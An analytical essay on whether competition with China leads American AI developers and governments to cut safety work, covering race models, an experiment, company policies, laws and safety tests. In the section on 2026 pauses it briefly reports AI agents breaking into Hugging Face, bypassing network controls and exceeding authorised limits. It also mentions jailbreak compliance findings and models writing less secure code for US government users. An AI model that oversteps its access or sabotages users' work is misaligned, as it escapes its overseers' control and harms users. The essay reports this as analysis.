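President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but his administration had already chosen its direction. He had presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January, and two days later he ordered officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI. They published it in July, and he signed an order the same day to speed up federal permits for data centres. DeepSeek probably made these policies easier to defend. Qian writes that many people are still living in the "DeepSeek shock", even though tests have consistently put Chinese models months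 behind.

Kimi K3 is a useful comparison with R1 because it also came close to the best American models in ability, but its price was much nearer to theirs. Share prices fell most at other Chinese developers, which suggests that investors saw them as Moonshot's nearest competitors. American developers released new products soon afterwards, but they had already been doing so often. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because it could not meet demand, which limited how many customers it could take from any competitor. Taboga warns against attributing either set of share-price changes to a release. Both came during an earnings season, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected markets in July 2026.

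### American rivals or Chinese ones

A simple calculation supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race is among American companies, at least in the timing of new models. Suppose an American developer has an American rival two months behind it and a Chinese rival six and a half months behind. If it delays its next model by three months, the American rival leads for a month, while the Chinese rival is still three and a half months short and would take the lead only if the delay exceeded six and a half months. A company deciding when to release a model therefore has more reason to worry about its American rivals. Chinese competition matters more when a decision covers all American developers at once, as a law would.

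A Chinese developer can still take customers from American companies without overtaking them. Running the same set of tests cost 57% less with Kimi K3 than with Claude Fable 5, and many buyers will accept a slightly weaker model at that price. This competition should be strongest on routine work, where it lowers prices and increases use. It could also push American developers to improve their best models faster, since cheaper competitors cannot yet match them.

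Rivalry with China can speed up AI development even when American companies use it as an excuse for what they already want to do. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and Meta would profit from such actions whatever China did. If an official approves a power plant only because of China, the rivalry has sped up the project, even if the developer wanted the plant purely for profit. The rivalry made no difference if the official would have approved the plant anyway for the jobs and tax revenue.

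The available evidence seldom distinguishes these cases. The capability gap does not show how fast either country would have moved alone, because it only compares them with each other. Rising spending could equally reflect fear of China, fear of American rivals or strong demand. Internal schedules would be better evidence, especially if a company moved a release after a Chinese launch and recorded why. So would permit records in which officials explained what they would have done without Chinese competition. Without such records, the most reasonable estimate is that China has sped up the development of American frontier models only slightly, and has done more to make AI cheaper and more open.

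American competition probably speeds up Chinese development more than Chinese competition speeds up American development. Chinese companies fought their "hundred-model war" after ChatGPT had shown that the product worked and people wanted it. They have since learned from American research and copied American models' answers. Without an American industry, Chinese developers might have had more chips, but they would have had to work out for themselves what to build.

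## Why competitors may underinvest in safety

A developer can release an AI model sooner by testing it for two weeks instead of six, or by moving chips from safety research to training. The fourth premise is that rivalry makes developers do this more than they would without a competitor. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this choice in several ways. Most of their models describe firms, and nearly all of the numbers are assumptions, so the models are better at showing what the incentive to cut safety work depends on than how strong it is.

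### When cutting corners pays

Suppose two equally good developers compete for a prize worth *W*, and the runner-up gets *L*. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 70% of the time, but adds a probability *r* of a disaster in which it loses everything. On average, cutting corners pays if

(1 − *r*) × (0.7*W* + 0.3*L*) > 0.5*W* + 0.5*L*,

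which rearranges to

*r* < 0.2 × (*W* − *L*) / (0.7*W* + 0.3*L*).

If first place is worth 100 and second place 0, being careful is worth 50 and cutting corners is worth 70 × (1 − *r*), so cutting corners is the better choice whenever *r* is below about 29%. If second place is worth 80 instead, being careful is worth 90 and cutting corners is worth 94 × (1 − *r*), so cutting corners is better only if *r* is below about 4%. Shared gains reduce the incentive to cut corners because the developer has less to win by coming first and more to lose in a disaster.

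Only the ratio between the winner's prize and the runner-up's matters. Prizes of 10 and 8 give the same 4% as prizes of 100 and 80, so China's low profit margins do not by themselves make corner-cutting more attractive. How much the runner-up gets relative to the winner matters much more. Alibaba can come second in AI and still sell cloud computing. The prizes may be much closer to 100 and 0 for a start-up whose founder must buy back the investors' shares after a missed deadline, or for an American start-up that must keep raising money to pay for its data centres.

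The temptation also depends on what the rival does. Suppose a disaster at either developer ruins both, the prizes are 100 and 0, and *r* is 20%. The table shows one developer's average payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 24 |
| Developer cuts corners | 56 | 32 |

Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but when both cut corners, each gets 32 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 35%, a developer does better by being careful when its rival is careful (50 against 45.5) and by cutting corners when its rival does (21 against 19.5). Either outcome can then last, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other.

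### Hostility, information and the number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams developing AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster.

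The paper calls *e* enmity, but ordinary commercial rivalry can produce it too. For the prizes above, *e* is 1 − *L*/*W*, so it is 1 if the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, and 0.2 if the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 80.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × *e* × *s*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

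*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If *e* is 0.2, both choose total safety.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
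|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility and more teams make disaster more likely in every column. Disaster is also more likely when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk, however. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 4), each team knows only its own strength, and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

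When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the second-place team, which trails it in capability by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team must lower its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. This is worth doing only if *s* − Δ is more than the (1 − *e*) × *s* it can expect from losing. The leader can therefore be as safe as *s* = Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

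A third team therefore has no effect on the leader's precautions. If the leader and its closest rival are both American, as they are now, a Chinese developer several months behind gives the leader no additional reason to cut corners. If the American companies merged or agreed to slow down, the Chinese developer would become the closest rival and would then affect the leader's precautions. But real developers know one another's strength only roughly, so a distant competitor may still worry them.

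### The danger that rivals share

A disaster at one company could ruin its competitors too, but the company has a financial reason to care only about its own loss. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality and combines it with the contest for customers. Gan models three labs in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that hurries reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

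One more month of delay usually lowers the total danger by some amount *V*, measured in percentage points of accumulated risk. The three labs together would accept the delay under a common rule if

*V* ≥ *r*,

where *r* is now the monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for future profits. A lab that competes with *N* − 1 others accepts it only if

*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π,

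where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. The discount rate counts *N* times because each lab would lose only one-*N*th of what a catastrophe destroys. The last term is the chance of taking the prize from another lab, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. With Gan's numbers (*r* = 0.25%, *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the competing lab requires about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as the common rule.

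| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months are an assumption. Gan took them and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then set κ to the value that makes the three labs behave this way. Only the 69 months are a result, and they depend on these inputs. The common rule also maximises the labs' joint profits, so it leaves out both the public's benefit from getting AI sooner and the public's losses in a catastrophe.

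The common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe by less if full-speed development is less dangerous to begin with. If the starting risk is 25%, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they did not ask specifically about a period of rapid development. A reader who starts from those figures would need a different version of the model.

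Gan attributes most of the extra danger to the contest for the prize, but the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first in the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. Neither figure is the contest's true share, because the two causes multiply each other.

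Gan's model is more useful for comparing remedies. If only one lab slows to the pace the common rule would set, the others cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If every lab must raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, the labs also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits without limiting speed, would not slow the race in the model.

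In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the race. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Chinese open-weight releases are far from complete openness because developers keep their research private for months before publishing a finished model. Gan's model also places all the labs in one country and leaves out foreign rivals that could use the published discoveries.

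*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry with a fixed total pool of resources. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

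A firm may join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival will build AGI whatever the firm does, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to the firm. Staying out is then worth −30. Joining raises the risk to 33% but gives the firm an even chance of a prize worth 20 if there is no catastrophe. Joining is therefore worth −33 + 0.5 × 0.67 × 20, or about −26, which is better than staying out.

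This could explain why some executives warn about AI, spend billions on it and ask for rules that bind everyone. A company that hoped regulation would burden its smaller competitors might behave the same way, so the behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

According to UChicago Harris, when few firms compete, giving each of them more resources can improve safety, because they spend some of the extra on precautions. Chip controls could therefore make a Chinese developer both slower and less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not model export controls, but their result is a reason not to assume that a developer with fewer chips is safer.

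### When rivals can restrain each other

Competitors sometimes limit their speed without any agreement to do so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their AI development speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

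Let λ be the average danger from racing. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the firms race. Growing quickly together is worth more to them than avoiding the danger.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*) × α, racing by both firms cannot last. The danger is so great that a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.
- Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm paces if it expects the other to do so, and races if it expects a race.

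Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. The thresholds are then 0.5 and 1, so firms race when the danger is 0.4. If safety research speeds up and *g* rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger rules out permanent racing. Faster safety research therefore reduces both the danger and what firms give up by holding back.

In the middle range, pacing depends on how soon each firm discovers that the other has sped up. A company that keeps its best model secret for six months can build a large lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes impossible if discovery takes too long, except when the danger is very high.

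Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since teams in their model take the fewest risks when they know nothing about one another. The results differ because these teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they must take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously, so they can also use information to respond when a rival speeds up. AI developers release several models a year, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a final race to build AI that can do its own research might be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

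### From firms to governments

Fudenberg and Koh designed their model for profit-maximising firms, but they think its results might also apply to the United States and China. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the two countries directly and asks why both are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. In Tan's model, as in the example of the firm that would rather nobody built AGI, the prospect of shared ruin does not affect either side's decision.

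A government has more to lose in a catastrophe than a company does because it is responsible for a whole population, so it should accept less risk for the same prize. But it may also think that coming second is far worse for a country than for a company, which would make it willing to accept more risk. In the worked example, if officials value second place at −50 because they fear domination, and a disaster still counts as 0, being careful is worth 25 and cutting corners is worth 55 × (1 − *r*). Cutting corners would then be the better choice at any risk below about 55%.

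Such officials would be treating domination as worse than disaster. If they instead considered disaster worse and valued it at −100, cutting corners would be worthwhile only at risks below about 19%. The answer for governments therefore depends on how leaders rank two outcomes that neither country has experienced, which commercial data can't determine.

### An experiment with 338 people

Models of competition assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple game. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more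 money that round.

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players shared them. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%.

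The data supported neither of the two main predictions registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their risk attitudes did not predict their choices.

The rules of the game may explain the lack of difference, because a small amount of unsafe play greatly raised a player's expected winnings in both versions. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so the expected prize was 90, compared with 50 for a tie.

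In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onward. When the players were level and the participant had just chosen Safe, the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

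The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe while the opponent chose Safe, a player who was ahead was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

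Even the clearest result is only partly relevant to the fourth premise. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether having one makes people cut more corners. The prize always went to the winner alone, so the experiment did not test the prediction that a good second prize makes people more careful. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt many others. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, without the engineers, lawyers and regulators who influence a company's decisions.

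### When safety wins customers

Safety has so far been treated only as a disadvantage, but customers may avoid a developer known for cutting corners. In the worked example with prizes of 100 and 0, cutting corners raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below about 29%. If lost customers reduce the 70% to 55%, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 9%. If they reduce it to less than 50%, cutting corners is never worthwhile.

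In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that competition can increase spending on safety. The paper considers a theoretical market in which one company provides an AI model and several others use it to build products, such as travel agencies' chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from the others. Competing agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

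The company that provides the underlying model has a weaker incentive. Suppose $10 million of additional safety training would save the travel agencies $15 million, and the provider could recover half of the saving through higher fees. It would receive $7.5 million and lose $2.5 million overall, even though the industry as a whole would gain. Tsoy concludes that the provider may therefore spend too little on safety.

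Open weights probably make this worse, because competitors can sell access to the same model, as they soon did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. If Z.ai had paid for more safety training, its competitors' customers would have benefited too, but Z.ai could not have charged them for it. The Chinese combination of open models and low prices thus weakens a developer's commercial reason to invest in safety, even without pressure from American rivals. The developer may still have other reasons, such as Chinese regulation or its reputation with business customers.

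Customers also have to be able to judge safety. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that being able to check what AI systems do will become one of a company's most defensible advantages, because the work itself will be cheap and trust scarce. They also argue that checking will fall behind as AI takes on longer, more complicated tasks. People can judge a chatbot's reply or a short piece of code in seconds, but an agent that has worked alone for a week may have made mistakes nobody notices for months. Firms may then profit from using systems they have not checked, while others bear part of the risk.

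Commercial pressure for safety is strongest when the buyer suffers the harm and can trace it to the product. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its customers' records. It has much less reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger design a biological weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the damage and could buy the same banking features from a less careful developer. Tsoy's results also cover only everyday errors, not catastrophes. For the most serious dangers, a developer that spends more on safety than its competitors must usually fund the difference from its own profits, unless a law or an insurer makes the others spend as much.

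## What firms and governments did about safety under competition

Rivalry gives developers a reason to cut safety work, but they may not act on it. Showing that competition with China weakened safety in a particular case requires evidence that somebody dropped or shortened a safety measure because of competition, and that the competitor was Chinese. Without evidence of who the competitor was, the case may show only the effect of competition among American developers.

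### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, such as filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

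Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and recommends stricter ones that it will not promise to adopt alone.

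The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

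A single competitor with weak safeguards can release Anthropic from both promises. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reached this level within a few months of one another with strong safeguards, Anthropic would have no lead, so the first promise would not apply, but the second would. If a Chinese developer were also about to reach this level with weak safeguards, the second promise would lapse too. Anthropic does not define "soon", so it is unclear whether a developer six months behind would count.

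Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two used to. For example, if models normally advance by a factor of 9 in a year, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency, they would have to advance by a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic would not count a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress at its usual pace. The promises to delay might therefore not apply for some time, even as AI does more of the company's research.

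Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's supporters and critics have argued over how firm it was. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The old policy did have a narrow exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The new policy's exceptions cover ordinary competition. In April Anthropic softened the change by adding that it might pause in other cases too, and under the July text it would "strongly consider" doing so.

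Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had appeared. A single company might also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". If nobody could build a required safeguard, the old pledge might have meant an indefinite pause, which would hurt a company far more if it had rivals.

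Anthropic dropped a safety promise, and competition was one of its stated reasons. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before having to keep it. It also took on some new duties, including reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic named no foreign competitor in explaining the change, and its nearest competitors are American. Its closest reference to the rivalry with China was a complaint that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

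### OpenAI's exception and its shorter tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

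These conditions are stricter than matching the competition, but they could still let the total danger grow through a series of small increases. Suppose a developer releases a model that raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by one percentage point. Many would-be attackers would then have the help they need, so a similar model from OpenAI might add only a tenth of a point. OpenAI could truthfully call that a small increase, and the next developer could say the same about its own model.

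The exception covers rivals from any country. A Chinese open-weight release could plausibly trigger it because nobody could withdraw the release afterwards. OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception, and would have to say so publicly if it did. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Press reports about testing are better evidence that developers have cut corners. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported that OpenAI rushed its safety work on GPT-4o to announce the model before a Google conference.

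Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Shorter tests are not always worse, but they cannot find dangers that take weeks of experimenting to appear. These reports fit the fourth premise better than Anthropic's policy change does, because they describe shorter tests of real products, though all the named competitors were American.

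### Pauses and delays in 2026

In 2026 several American developers slowed down for safety despite competition. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and it postponed its largest planned training run until late August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September another agent bypassed OpenAI's network controls, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

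OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the decision and accepted that the company's new safety requirements would slow releases. Twelve days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They called for shared safety standards but thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

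Monitoring uses compute continuously, and OpenAI estimates that checking its models' activity takes about 20% as much compute as the activity itself. If monitoring took up a tenth of all the company's compute, OpenAI would fall about two weeks behind an equally equipped rival that did no monitoring. This assumes that a twofold difference in compute corresponds to 3.25 months, as in the estimate of China's lag. The delay would be noticeable but much shorter than the lead over China.

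OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, so its pauses are limited evidence that firms can be cautious under competition. The company admitted in August that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether it neglected this work because it was hurrying to keep up with rivals or because it had underestimated the danger.

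On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). According to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, which makes it more informative than the company's pause of some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

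Amodei noted that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose its place among them with a six-week delay, but six weeks is only about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead over China. The delay affects when training starts, and Anthropic could make up some of the time later or keep improving its present models.

Meta is a weaker case. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He had a reason to describe the delay as a safety decision, because he used it to suggest that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

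### China as an argument against regulation

China appears far more often in American arguments about regulation than in companies' safety policies. The consultancy American Global Strategies argues that heavy rules on training models, or different rules in every state, would weaken American tools and strengthen the country's adversaries. It also calls Chinese industries "paradoxically very lightly regulated", which may be true of some, but a Chinese company needs official clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and an American company generally does not. The consultancy accepts that some AI regulation is important as long as it does not hold back innovation, a condition that could exclude nearly all rules, since almost any rule burdens companies to some degree.

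The clearest case of a government dropping a safety measure came in January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked a Biden order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. His replacement order three days later made American dominance in AI the goal. Foreign competition was therefore part of the official reasoning, though Republicans also objected to the Biden order on ideological grounds and might have revoked it even without competition from China.

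Attempts to block state laws have had mixed results. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill on safety testing. Opponents had said the bill would help China, but Newsom said he vetoed it because it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies had to be free of burdensome rules to win a race with the country's adversaries.

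California and New York have both passed AI safety laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. It also requires them to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices meet the California law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

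These laws mainly require developers to disclose what they do. They let companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and the penalties are small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at $65 billion a year. Lawmakers may have chosen modest rules partly to answer fears about competitiveness, but they did pass laws despite the argument about competing with China.

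The US government has restricted American models even though doing so could help Chinese competitors. Days after a June 2026 government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). The rise suggests that investors expected Z.ai to benefit from the order, though the new model would have helped its shares anyway. The government later lifted the restrictions.

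### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes four layers of safety controls and audits, including controls within each company, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

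The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor finds that a company has skipped a test, the company doesn't have to fix the problem. It would probably face consequences only if customers, employees, investors or a regulator with other powers learned of the finding. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

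The accord adds to American safety practice, so it does not support the claim that governments respond to competition by removing safeguards. But it is voluntary, which fits the administration's reluctance to impose anything that might slow American companies. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for stronger common standards.

### What China requires

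China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information and keep out content the government forbids, including material that threatens state power or national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, a category officials interpret to include ordinary chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

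A supporting technical standard sets out tests that a model must pass before its developer can launch a public service in China. The provider must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. To prevent it from refusing everything, the standard allows it to refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions.

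Rules on humanlike AI, such as virtual companions, followed in July 2026. The government's draft of December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba responded by planning to disable custom humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

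The 2023 rules leave out much of what worries American safety researchers. They exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can train a powerful model and use it privately without going through this process. The incidents that led OpenAI to stop training in 2026 happened before release, when these rules would not have applied. The required tests also focus on what a model writes, and do much less to check whether it could escape human control or help an expert build a weapon. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss these dangers, but it is voluntary.

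Chinese developers have published less about how they would handle those dangers. In May 2024 Z.ai joined Western companies in promising to publish a safety framework before a summit in February 2025, but it missed the deadline. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a shorter set of commitments in December 2024. The most detailed Chinese framework of 2025 came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, rather than from a leading commercial developer. A company may do safety work without publishing a policy, but outsiders then cannot tell whether competition has led it to do less.

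### How Chinese models do in safety tests

CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Washington Examiner article that quotes these results also reports that the DeepSeek model repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

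CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces chip controls on China and promotes American technology abroad. That is a reason for other testers to repeat its work, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large for a slight bias to explain. The age of the results is a greater limitation, because DeepSeek has since replaced the 2025 models that CAISI tested.

The consultancy Booz Allen found that Chinese models wrote less secure code when they inferred that the user worked for the US government. Booz Allen earns most of its money from that government and sells it cybersecurity services. The developers may have planned this behavior, or the models may have picked up the association from their training data. A Washington Examiner columnist, a retired Air Force intelligence officer who wants allies to buy American AI, accepts that such evidence does not prove Chinese developers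 have deliberately hidden flaws in their models.

A model can produce these results and still pass China's strict approval process. It can refuse 95% of forbidden questions when an examiner asks them plainly, yet answer most of them when someone disguises the request. The models probably repeat government narratives because regulation requires Chinese developers to keep their services within official limits on political speech.

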